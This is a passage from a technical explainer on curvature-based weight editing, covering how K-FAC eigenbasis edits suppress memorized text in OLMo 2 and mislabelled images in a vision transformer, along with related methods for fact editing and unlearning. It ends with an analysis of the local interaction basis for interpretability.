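In the 7-billion-parameter model, they kept 60% of the mass in six matrices, the gate and up projections of layers 23, 24 and 25. Each MLP layer of OLMo 2 has a gate and an up projection, which read from the residual stream, and a down projection, which writes back to it. EigenDamage deletes whole rows and columns of C, but this mask can delete single pairs. The edited matrices keep their size and full rank, so the edit doesn't make the model smaller.

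The eigenvectors and the ranking can be computed without knowing which passages the model has memorized, but the choice of layers and threshold depends on that knowledge. Merullo and colleagues tried thresholds from 60% to 90% and many sets of up to three layers, then picked the best combination using half of their 1,000 memorized passages. They hope that a better understanding of the method will make it unnecessary to know which passages are memorized.

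The other half of the passages was held out for validation, as the paper's appendix makes clear, although Goodfire's plain-language explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes it as data that both methods had trained on. It still comes from the same corpus as the half used for tuning. A harder test is a set of 512 famous quotations, which were not used for training or tuning. The model counts as reciting a quotation if it produces the last eight tokens exactly.

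### How much recitation remains

The main competing method, BalancedSubnet, is supervised. It learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a given set of memorized passages and stays low on other text. Merullo and colleagues also tried truncating the SVD of the weight matrices, which needs data only to choose its settings. The table gives the share of passages that each model reproduced exactly and its perplexity on ordinary text.

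| Model and edit | Training text | Famous quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |

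The results on quotations are the best evidence for the K-FAC edit. BalancedSubnet suppressed text similar to its training examples but left most quotations intact, as expected of a method that learns from particular passages. The K-FAC edit removed most of both kinds of text.

The K-FAC edit is less clearly better than BalancedSubnet on ordinary text. It raised perplexity less in the 7-billion-parameter model but more in the 1-billion-parameter model. BalancedSubnet also preserved the original ranking of likely next tokens better, with an agreement score of 0.97 against 0.91. However, BalancedSubnet's failures are much more obvious. On many memorized prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model edited with BalancedSubnet just repeated the word "measure", while the model with the K-FAC edit usually wrote something fluent.

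In the larger model, the SVD edit did about as well as K-FAC. They differed by about seven of 512 quotations, and the SVD edit had slightly lower perplexity. If we also count near-verbatim answers, K-FAC did better on quotations (23.8% against 30.4%) and worse on training text (8.8% against 6.8%). So for this model, it's hard to argue that suppressing memorized text requires curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that W may be most sensitive along the leading eigenvectors of A, which would make the two edits similar, but they did not check this directly. In the smaller model, K-FAC did clearly better on quotations. Measuring the gradients' contribution would require an edit that uses only the eigenvectors of A, and neither comparison includes one.

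The edit suppresses recitation but may not erase the memorized information from the model. When Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompts, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. BalancedSubnet had a similar weakness. Merullo and colleagues also expect that further training could bring memorized passages back. Some very familiar text, such as the preamble to the US Constitution, survived the edit.

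Verbatim recitation is generally fragile, because one wrong token breaks it. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads from several language models. One of them, GPT-2 XL, is an older model that had memorized about 5,000 of the test passages. Removing heads at random left only 330, compared with 473 when the heads were chosen to preserve language modelling. But random removal also severely damaged the model. In a related experiment, its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to 20%. A drop in recitation therefore proves little unless we also measure how much general ability the model loses.

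### Image classifiers with wrong labels

Merullo and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing them. These images differ from the rest only in their labels, so an unusual type of input cannot explain the results.

Merullo and colleagues edited the network by keeping 75% of the curvature mass in the first and last MLP layers. On the mislabelled images, the rate at which the network gave the memorized wrong label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the rate at which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A network trained without any random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to those labels.

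Truncating the SVD removed just as many wrong labels, but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images (67.8%). This comparison supports the curvature coordinates more strongly than the language results do, because K-FAC preserved more of the network's ability at the same level of suppression.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, affects how cleanly the two kinds of image separate. Merullo and colleagues trained several versions of the model with different amounts of weight decay. More of it usually produced a sharper difference between the bands, with a large increase at around the standard setting of 0.3.

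### Facts, arithmetic and logic

The K-FAC edit affected some skills more than others. On selected benchmarks, the edited 7-billion-parameter model's scores were 95–106% of the original on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, 74–86% on facts recalled from memory, and 66–74% on arithmetic. The table shows some of the individual scores, in per cent.

| Task | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
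|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA, with source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |

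On TriviaQA, the edited model lost 13 points when it had to recall the answers and four when it could read them. It can still use information in the prompt, but has lost some of the information in its weights.

The losses were concentrated in the rarer facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's largest city or the lead singer of a band. Accuracy on common relations changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company chief executives, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. This pattern is what dilution predicts, although the ordering by rarity is rough because the researchers took it from a measure related to frequency in an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

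In an example from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and got both multiplications right, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

The gains in logic deserve more caution. On Boolean expressions, the edited model got 12 more answers right out of 250. Merullo and colleagues print one answer that the edit appeared to fix, for the expression "False or not (True) and False". The edited model reached the right answer through two mistakes, first grouping the terms wrongly and then evaluating the first group as true when it is false. Scores also fell noticeably on some reasoning tasks outside the main selection, including from 70.8% to 62.4% on one about following directions.

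Shares of the original score are not quite comparable between tasks either. A model reduced to guessing at random on the Boolean questions would still keep 65% of its original score, because half of its guesses would be right, while random guesses on GSM8K would almost never be right. The main finding that logic mostly survived still holds, but the exact order of the tasks is less meaningful.

### Is arithmetic memorized?

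Goodfire compares the model's arithmetic to the way people rely on multiplication tables. Only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers exist, so a large model could have stored many of the sums. The activations partly fit this idea. In the layers that Merullo and colleagues edited, two-digit sums activated the bottom of the spectrum relatively more than clean text did, as memorized passages do.

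But the result would be the same if the model calculated its answers with precise mechanisms that it doesn't need for most text. Merullo and colleagues cite evidence that language models add numbers by a trigonometric method, and other evidence that they use a collection of narrow rules of thumb. Either mechanism could occupy directions with low average curvature. They say they can only speculate about which explanation is right.

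A third possibility is that arithmetic is easily disrupted, because every digit has to be correct and a word problem takes several steps. A model that gets each step right 91% of the time solves about 68% of four-step problems. At 82% per step, it solves 45%. A modest loss of precision would be enough to produce the drop on GSM8K, but it can't explain the losses on single two-digit sums.

Much cruder damage has a similar effect. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested models after removing whole layers and found frequent failures in elementary sums. It scored only the first token of each answer on 200 problems, so long chains of reasoning do not explain the failures. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), GSM8K was the most fragile of the benchmarks. Switching off a whole class of components in either of two models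 reduced its scores to zero in nearly every case. Scores on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods usually changed by less than 6%.

General fragility does not fully explain the drop in arithmetic scores. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, but it lowered GSM8K scores by only 6.5 points, compared with almost 23 for the K-FAC edit, and multistep arithmetic scores by two points, compared with 17.6. Arithmetic therefore seems to depend particularly on what the K-FAC edit removes. BalancedSubnet is not an ideal control, because it switches off a small number of individual weights. A fairer control would delete random coordinates from the same six matrices until perplexity rose by the same amount.

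One could test whether the model memorized its answers or calculates them with rarely used mechanisms by comparing sums that appear often in the training data with sums that never appear. If the model memorized its answers, it should already do much worse on the unseen sums before the edit. If it calculates them, the edit should harm both kinds about equally. This comparison is feasible for OLMo because its training data is public.

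### Curvature mass is not saliency

The mask ranks coordinates by curvature alone, whereas EigenDamage's saliency also accounts for how much of each coordinate the weight matrix contains, so the two rankings can be completely different.

Take the earlier curvature grid

[[12, 4], [3, 1]]

and suppose the coefficients are

[[0.1, 2], [1, 4]].

The total curvature mass is 20, so a 60% mask keeps only the first coordinate, which has a mass of 12. The weights have a coefficient of only 0.1 on that coordinate, so its saliency is ½ × 0.1² × 12 = 0.06. The three deleted coordinates have saliencies of 8, 1.5 and 8, which sum to 17.5. The mask therefore keeps 60% of the curvature but only 0.3% of the saliency, so the threshold does not measure how much of the layer's function survives.

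A rule that ignores coefficients might still be better at removing memorized text. If training stored a passage as a large coefficient along a rarely used direction, ranking by saliency would partly protect that coordinate because the coefficient is large, while ranking by curvature mass would not. Merullo and colleagues did not compare the rules. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a code repository on Hugging Face, is meant to compare them on the 1-billion-parameter model, but it lists only the results expected from the original paper. A useful comparison would match the two edits on perplexity and then count the quotations the model still recites after each.

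The curvature estimates are also K-FAC's uncorrected products. In the earlier example with 80% prose and 20% code, K-FAC estimated 0.64 for the prose pair, 0.16 for each mixed pair and 0.04 for the code pair. A mask that keeps 90% of the mass would retain both mixed pairs, which no text uses, and delete the code pair. With EK-FAC's measured values of 0.8 and 0.2, the same mask would keep prose and code. Such underestimates could help remove memorized passages, but could also cause some of the damage to rare facts and arithmetic.

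### The exact Fisher matrix

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in networks small enough to compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix, which avoids K-FAC's approximation errors. They projected a layer's weights onto the leading eigenvectors of this matrix and discarded the rest. Unlike K-FAC's eigenvectors, these need not have rank one, so the experiment tests the link between curvature and memorization, not K-FAC's coordinates.

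They first trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping about 45 eigenvectors preserved nearly full accuracy on the photographs but left accuracy on the noise images below 30%. The last layer showed no separation, as accuracy on photographs and noise rose together when they kept more eigenvectors. Merullo and colleagues had found a strong separation in the last layer of their vision transformer, so the useful layers evidently vary between networks.

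The choice of data for computing the Fisher matrix also mattered. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they computed the matrix from correctly labelled images only, the leading eigenvectors of all layers together favoured the true classification. When they included the mislabelled images, this no longer held for the network as a whole, though it still held in some individual layers. This weakens the idea of an edit that needs no knowledge of what the model memorized, because someone has to identify the correctly labelled data.

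Bernstein and colleagues also measured how many images contribute to each eigenvector's curvature. Photographs dominated the top of the first layer's spectrum and noise images contributed mainly at the bottom, which fits the averaging argument. But mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio across the whole spectrum, even though projecting that layer's weights affected them differently, so dilution cannot fully explain the results for wrong labels.

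They could also sometimes erase a single example. Removing the nine leading eigenvectors of one photograph's Fisher matrix reduced test accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1%. Doing the same with one noise image's matrix reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%. So the memorized noise images' directions are not completely separate, although the simplest version of the argument assumes they are.

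Results were more encouraging for small transformers trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input. When the training data contained few rules, the transformers first learned to infer unfamiliar rules, then got worse at this as they memorized the training set. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors of one MLP layer recovered about half of the performance on unfamiliar rules lost since the best point in training. Doing the same to the adjacent attention layer only made performance worse.

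A linear model shows how deleting weights can improve predictions. Each of n training examples has r useful features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify the example but carry no information about its label. Some labels are wrong. The barcodes match the errors slightly by chance, so the fitted model uses them to memorize the errors. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

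σ² d / (n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is 0.11σ². With 500 barcode features, it is 1.02σ².

This assumes that the barcode features are already known. Eigenvectors can separate a useful feature from the barcodes only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), in units where each barcode feature has a variance of 1. This threshold is about 1.3 in the example with 100 barcode features. Useful features below the threshold mix with the barcodes, so deleting low-variance directions removes both. The loss of rare facts in OLMo looks like the same problem.

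### Writing into flat directions

Other methods store new information in the flat part of the spectrum. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) updates facts in a language model without disturbing its other abilities. It computes K-FAC factors on text that represents those abilities. At each step of training on the new facts, it rotates the gradient into the eigenbasis, sets the high-curvature coordinates to zero and rotates it back. Performance on a set of general-ability benchmarks, including GSM8K, fell by less than 1% on average. In an image classifier small enough to compare K-FAC with the exact Hessian, the two preserved earlier abilities almost equally well.

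Changing flat directions hurts GSM8K performance in one method but not in the other, possibly because the changes differ in size. Deleting a coordinate changes it by its whole coefficient, however large, so a direction can be flat enough for small additions and still contain something the model needs. For example, with a curvature of 1 and a coefficient of 4, deleting the coordinate gives a predicted loss increase of 8, while changing it by 0.1 gives an increase of 0.005.

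*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the steep directions more strictly. It removes the leading eigenvectors of S and A separately and allows only changes in which both the input and output directions are flat. For the grid [[12, 4], [3, 1]], a 60% threshold on each factor leaves only the coordinate with a curvature of 1. Ranking the products, as Ikram and colleagues do, would leave 4, 3 and 1. The stricter rule excludes some harmless directions but requires far less storage. It also limits the predicted increase in a layer's loss to half the largest remaining curvature times the squared size of the change.

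Xiao and colleagues also point out that projecting gradients can fail with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient by a different amount and can push the update back into steep directions. They project the update itself, so it stays in the flat space with any optimizer. Their models learned mathematics and programming about as well as models trained with competing methods, and lost less general knowledge.

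The same restriction works for unlearning. On two benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues suppressed chosen information by training only along flat directions, and kept other knowledge close to the level of a model retrained without that information. The suppressed information may not have been stored in the flat directions, though, because training could have added something there that counteracts information stored in steeper ones.

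## How the eigenbasis relates to the local interaction basis

Flat directions can hold memorized text or take in new facts, but they also make a network harder to interpret, because if a weight can change without affecting what the network does, we learn little about the computation from its value. The local interaction basis (LIB) is a coordinate system for a layer's activations, designed to remove this freedom. It is derived from K-FAC's approximation of the Hessian, but its axes differ from those of the K-FAC eigenbasis. Its inventors also checked whether individual directions have recognizable meanings, in small networks and in language models.

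### Weights that are free to change

If two inputs to a layer are always equal, only the sum of their weights affects the output, so the rows (3, 1) and (2, 2) of W give identical outputs. Two networks that differ only in this row therefore behave identically even though their weight matrices differ. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of freedom in the weights hides a network's structure, and that a good representation should not depend on it.

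Equal training loss is too weak a test of whether two sets of weights do "the same thing", because two networks can make different mistakes and have the same average loss. A stricter test uses a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. The original weights are always at a minimum of this loss, wherever training stopped. The residuals are also zero there, so the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix exactly.

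Up to a constant factor, the entry of this Hessian that links W_ij to W_kl is the average over inputs of

a_j a_l Σ_m (∂z_m/∂s_i)(∂z_m/∂s_k),

where z holds the network's final outputs and s = W a is the layer's output. The derivatives ∂z_m/∂s_i form a matrix called the Jacobian. Linear dependence among the activations or among the Jacobians gives this Hessian eigenvalues of zero.

If some fixed combination of activations is zero on every input, adding any multiple of its coefficients to any row of W leaves the outputs unchanged. Each such dependence gives the weights one direction per output of the layer in which they can move any distance. If moving s along some direction has no first-order effect on the final outputs, the Hessian gets one zero eigenvalue for each input of the layer, but moving the weights along the corresponding directions can still change the loss. For example, if a network's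 output is s², with s = w a and w = 0, the derivative 2s is zero on every input, so the curvature is zero, but moving w away from zero still raises the behavioural loss in proportion to w⁴.

In K-FAC, linear dependence among the activations gives A a zero eigenvalue, which makes a whole column of the curvature grid zero. Similarly, a zero eigenvalue of S makes a whole row zero.

Exact dependence is rare in real networks. But if activations along a direction have a root mean square of 0.01, changing the weight on that direction by 10 typically changes the output by only 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its effect falls below a chosen noise level, though they leave open how to choose that level.

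They connect this count to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that studies how fast the volume of low-loss weight settings shrinks as the loss threshold falls. A network in a broad basin has fewer effective parameters than its size suggests, and the theory predicts it will generalize better. In the simplest case, where the loss is quadratic in some parameters and does not depend on the others, the effective number of parameters is the rank of the Hessian.

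The paper also describes a third source of freedom. If two ReLU neurons (which pass positive inputs and output zero for negative ones) are active on exactly the same inputs, one can mix the weights that enter them and undo the mixing in the weights that leave them. This changes weights in two layers at once, so it does not appear in K-FAC's separate blocks, and the interaction basis does not remove it.

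In an idealized case, removing a network's degrees of freedom can make its structure sparser. For ReLU networks with exactly dependent activations or exactly synchronized neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues construct a representation with at least one missing connection for every degree of freedom. They consider this construction too cumbersome for the approximate dependence found in real networks, and propose another basis for practical use.

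### From K-FAC's factors to a single basis

The practical version relies on the assumptions that one can average over activations and Jacobians separately, and that each eigenvector of the Hessian belongs mostly to one layer. The paper cites Martens and Grosse for both. Each layer's Hessian then becomes the Kronecker product of the average of a a^T and the average outer product of the Jacobians. K-FAC uses the same product, but with loss gradients instead of Jacobians. The paper also mentions EigenDamage as an earlier use of the approximation.

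This shared assumption can make both methods miss directions in which the weights are free to change. In the earlier example with prose and code, the true curvature along the mixed pairs was zero, so the weights are free to change along them. But neither A nor S had a zero eigenvalue, so a method that looks only for null directions of the two factors cannot find these directions.

K-FAC's eigenbasis uses the eigenvectors of the two factors as they are. Bushnaq and colleagues want directions for the activations a that enter the layer, whereas the Jacobian factor, K, describes its output s. The chain rule carries K back through the weights:

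M = W^T K W.

M measures how strongly the final outputs respond to changes in a. A direction of a is irrelevant if it never occurs in the data, which makes it a null direction of A. It is also irrelevant if W maps it to zero or to a direction that doesn't affect the final outputs, which makes it a null direction of M. The interaction basis is a set of coordinates in which A and M are both diagonal.

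Finding it takes two steps. The first whitens the activations by rotating them into the eigenbasis of A and dividing each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, which makes their covariance the identity. The second rotates the whitened activations into the eigenbasis that M has in the whitened coordinates. This makes M diagonal and keeps the covariance equal to the identity, since rotations leave the identity matrix unchanged.

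If K equals K-FAC's S, M in whitened coordinates is A^(1/2) W^T S W A^(1/2), up to a rotation. This is the stretched matrix S^(1/2) W A^(1/2) multiplied on the left by its transpose, so its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of the stretched matrix, which Chekalina and colleagues decompose to compress a layer. In the earlier layer with four weights, M is [[36, 12], [12, 8]], and its eigenvalues after whitening are 108 and 4. Half their sum is 56, the layer's total saliency. The leading feature measures the input along (2.5, 1), as the best rank-one replacement for that layer did. Keeping the leading features of the interaction basis is thus the best way to reduce a layer's rank under K-FAC's estimate of curvature.

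### How LIB works

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that looks only one layer ahead. The procedure runs backwards from the output.

1. Choose the layers to analyse and record their activations on a dataset.
2. In the last layer, subtract the mean and rotate into the principal components, without rescaling them.
3. Go back one layer. Subtract the mean, rotate into the principal components, drop those with practically no variance and divide each of the others by its standard deviation.
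4. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's LIB features with respect to these whitened activations. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix and take its SVD.
5. Rotate into the right singular vectors and drop those with singular values near zero. Multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value, scaled for the size of the dataset.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the layer before.

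The last multiplication makes a feature large if the next layer depends on it. (The main formula in the first paper divides at this step, but its appendix multiplies.) By default, LIB drops a principal component only if its value is below 10^(−15). So in practice it deletes very few weak directions, and mostly shrinks them and ranks them low.

The global interaction basis differs only in step 4, where it uses Jacobians to the final layer instead of the next layer. LIB takes less computation. It still carries information from the output, because the next layer's features are already scaled by their importance.

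LIB loses information by averaging over the data at each layer. Let D be the derivative of the next layer's activations with respect to this layer's, and let M' be the next layer's M. LIB's M is the average of D^T M' D, where M' is already an average over the data. The global version multiplies the derivatives through all the layers on each input and averages once at the end. The two agree in a linear network, where the derivatives are the same for every input, but they can differ in a nonlinear one. Suppose half the inputs are prose and half are code, and a feature affects the next layer only on prose, while the next layer's response affects the output only on code. If every derivative is either 1 or 0, the global M is zero, because one of the two derivatives is zero on every input. LIB computes ½ × ½ = ¼. K-FAC makes a similar error when it replaces the average of a product with a product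 of averages.

### Two bases for one space, or one

K-FAC defines its bases separately for each weight matrix, so a vector that is the output of one matrix and the direct input to another has two bases. The basis for the second matrix's input consists of the eigenvectors of the vector's covariance. The basis for the first matrix's output consists of the eigenvectors of the covariance of the gradient with respect to that vector. Both bases are orthonormal, but they usually differ. The local interaction basis (LIB) gives the space a single basis, which is usually not orthogonal.

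Suppose the vector has two entries, with

A = [[4, 0], [0, 1]] and M = [[1, 1], [1, 4]],

and ignore for now the differences between M and a gradient covariance. The reading matrix gets the original axes. The writing matrix gets a leading direction of about (0.29, 0.96), which is 73 degrees from the first axis. No rotation makes both matrices diagonal.

To whiten the activations, LIB divides the first entry by 2 and leaves the second alone. M becomes

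[[4, 2], [2, 4]],

with eigenvalues 6 and 2 and eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Multiplying the rotated coordinates by √6 and √2 gives the transformation

[[0.866, 1.732], [0.5, −1]].

The new features are 0.866 a_1 + 1.732 a_2 and 0.5 a_1 − a_2. They are uncorrelated, with variances of 6 and 2, and the Jacobian second moment with respect to them is the identity. A one-unit change in either feature therefore has the same mean squared effect downstream, so the variances can serve as importances.

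PCA would put a_1 first because it varies more. But the later layers are more sensitive to a_2, and variance times sensitivity is 4 for both. LIB breaks the tie using the off-diagonal entries of M, which reflect that raising both a_1 and a_2 has more effect than raising one and lowering the other.

The rows of the transformation are not perpendicular, so reading a feature and changing it involve different directions. Adding (0.577, 0.289) to the activations raises the first feature by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, but this vector is not a multiple of the first row. In an orthonormal basis such as K-FAC's, the two directions are the same.

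In return, LIB does not depend on arbitrary scales. If we multiply a_1 by 10 and adjust the later weights to compensate, A becomes [[400, 0], [0, 1]] and M becomes [[0.01, 0.1], [0.1, 4]]. After whitening, M is [[4, 2], [2, 4]] again, so the features take the same values as before on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues prove this in their first paper for every invertible linear change to the activations. After whitening, only a rotation or reflection remains of the change, and the eigenvectors rotate or reflect with it. K-FAC's eigenvectors do not have this guarantee, as the earlier rescaling example showed.

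The guarantee fails if two importances are equal. With M = [[1, 0], [0, 4]] in the example, both importances would be 4, so LIB would not determine a unique rotation of the whitened axes, even though A and M each have distinct eigenvalues.

A basis designed not to depend on the original axes may discard something that training put there. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) trained linear readouts for grammatical, perceptual and emotional features of text. In every model tested, the readout weights were concentrated on fewer units in the model's native basis than in random rotations of it. The native basis had only a small advantage before training, and the advantage grew during training. The comparison was with random rotations, however, so it doesn't show whether the native axes are better than PCA or LIB.

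### Where the comparison breaks down

M and K-FAC's S differ in several ways that the example ignored.

K-FAC averages gradients of the loss, while LIB averages Jacobians to the next layer. For squared error, this difference disappears in the global variant, because sampling labels around the model's own predictions gives gradients whose average outer product is the Jacobian factor K, up to a constant. For language models, a difference remains. Adding the same number to all of a model's output scores leaves its predicted probabilities unchanged, so S gives this shift no weight, but a plain Jacobian to the scores counts it. To remove this difference, the behavioural loss would have to be defined by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this option and say it would weight the outputs differently without changing the argument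 much.

Nonlinearities cause another mismatch. K-FAC measures gradients at s = W a, before the nonlinearity, while the next matrix's A describes activations after it. In an ordinary MLP, a ReLU therefore separates the writing matrix's gradient basis from the reading matrix's activation basis. The global variant avoids this because W^T S W carries the gradients back to the reading matrix's input, but this works only if a single matrix reads the activations. In the residual stream, several matrices read the same vector and a copy of it also passes directly to later layers, so M includes effects that no single layer's S contains.

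K-FAC uses uncentred averages, as does the interaction basis as first derived, but the versions that Bushnaq and colleagues tested, including the global one, subtract the mean. For an activation with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, K-FAC therefore uses the mean square, 10, while LIB uses the variance, 1. Subtracting the mean is reasonable for LIB because a constant activation does not help to tell inputs apart. K-FAC has reason to keep it, since changing the weights that multiply a constant activation shifts the output on every input, which can raise the loss.

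Even an uncentred global variant of LIB with KL divergence would describe activations, whereas the eigenbasis describes weights. Deleting a coefficient C_ij stops one input direction from affecting one output direction. The closest equivalent in LIB is a connection between features in neighbouring layers, whose strength has to be measured separately. LIB's axes are chosen to keep such connections few. The appendix to the first paper proves that in a deep linear network, each LIB feature connects to exactly one feature in the next layer. For nonlinear networks, nobody has proved that LIB gives the sparsest possible connections. C does not tend to be sparse, and in the layer with four weights none of its entries was zero.

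### Tests on small networks

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with PCA by representing each network as a graph, with features as nodes and their interactions as edges. They measured each edge's strength using integrated gradients. This method scales the activations from zero up to their actual values, averages the derivative of the later feature with respect to the earlier one along the way, and multiplies that average by the earlier feature's value. The edge's strength is the root mean square of this product over the data. They then removed edges, starting with the weakest, and counted how many the network needed to keep its performance. A basis that needs fewer edges has sparser interactions.

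In the first test, five small transformers with different random initializations learned modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. Earlier research had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so the results could be compared with a known answer.

LIB was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant directions. Bushnaq and colleagues checked the first 25 features between the attention and MLP layers of each of five models, looking for features that received input but affected nothing later. Counting roughly by eye, they report about 14 such features in the PCA basis and 3 in the LIB basis across the five models, with six of the PCA features coming from one model. In the layer just before the output, many PCA features were irrelevant and no LIB features were, but applying PCA after the final linear map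 could fix this.

LIB did not consistently separate the frequencies better. The table shows how many of the ten leading features in each layer had more than 90% of their variance explained by a single wave.

| Basis | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

LIB's higher total comes from the last model alone. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP layer in only three. An algorithm that finds clusters of strongly connected nodes separated the frequencies fairly well in the model chosen for display and less clearly in the others. The global variant made almost no difference. In the only model the paper gives numbers for, it needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB.

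The local interaction basis (LIB) did better on CIFAR-10 images, needing fewer edges than PCA in every layer of all five networks. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified only 47% to 48% of images correctly. In the network examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle. The direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network's output. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

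The labels "animal" and "vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its value on each image with the average for the correct group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some rise was expected, because the replacement gave the network part of the answer. The original network told animals from vehicles 88.2% of the time, so removing every confusion between the two groups, while leaving the rest of the classification unchanged, would raise accuracy to about 54% (47.6/88.2). The replacement had about the same effect. If the discarded variance had served another important function, the gain should have been smaller.

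Separating animals from vehicles is the clearest success for LIB. It fits the theory, because the distinction strongly affects the output but need not dominate pixel variance. However, it is also the broadest distinction in the dataset and is relevant to every image, so a feature that matters on one input in a thousand would be a harder test.

### Language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, and to TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories. The first four LIB directions of GPT2-small were easy to interpret because a token's position in the text explained about 97% of their variance. One marked the first token, one grew steadily with position, and two varied with position in waves.

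Most of the other directions made no sense. One responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, but it also responded to other text. Another had its highest values on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and its lowest on "cos", and neither helped to explain the text that activated it moderately. PCA directions were about equally hard to interpret, so rotating to fit the Jacobians did not help.

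The interactions stayed dense in both the LIB and PCA bases. One could remove 80% to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which Bushnaq and colleagues regard as a fairly large increase. LIB allowed slightly more removals than PCA in some layers of GPT2-small, though the results were noisy. Two sets of 768 features have about 590,000 possible connections, so about 59,000 would remain after removing 90%.

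LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, where it needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. This may be because the Jacobians for TinyStories-1M were computed from 10 million tokens, and those for GPT2-small from only 512,000. Bushnaq and colleagues did not repeat the GPT2-small experiment with more data, because they thought that even a similar improvement would leave the graph too dense to be useful.

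They speculate that the explanation is superposition, meaning that language models may represent more features than any basis has directions. They already knew of this possibility when they deliberately chose the simpler assumption. Apollo Research, the AI safety organization behind both papers, describes the choice in its blog post *The Local Interaction Basis* partly as a bet that differed from what the rest of the field was doing.

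A reader of the post suggested a different cause, that gradients miss important connections when an attention head's softmax is saturated. The head then gives nearly all its weight to one token, so small changes have no effect. The reply was that gradients taken along a path from a baseline, which should catch some of these connections, had given similar results.

The eigenbasis would face the same limit, because it builds all its coordinates from one perpendicular set of input directions and one perpendicular set of output directions. LIB could use non-perpendicular directions and still failed to find interpretable ones in GPT2-small. Another reader of the post pointed out that a small set of directions could be best for the weights even if the activations need an overcomplete set, but this would require a rather special, and possibly fragile, relationship to the data.

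The comparison with PCA is more directly relevant to the eigenbasis. The PCA directions that Bushnaq and colleagues found hard to interpret in GPT2-small are, apart from centring, the input half of the eigenbasis for any matrix that takes those activations as input. Their experiments provide less evidence about the output half, because they did not examine the eigenvectors of S and tested the global variant, which is closer to K-FAC, only on modular addition and TinyStories-1M.

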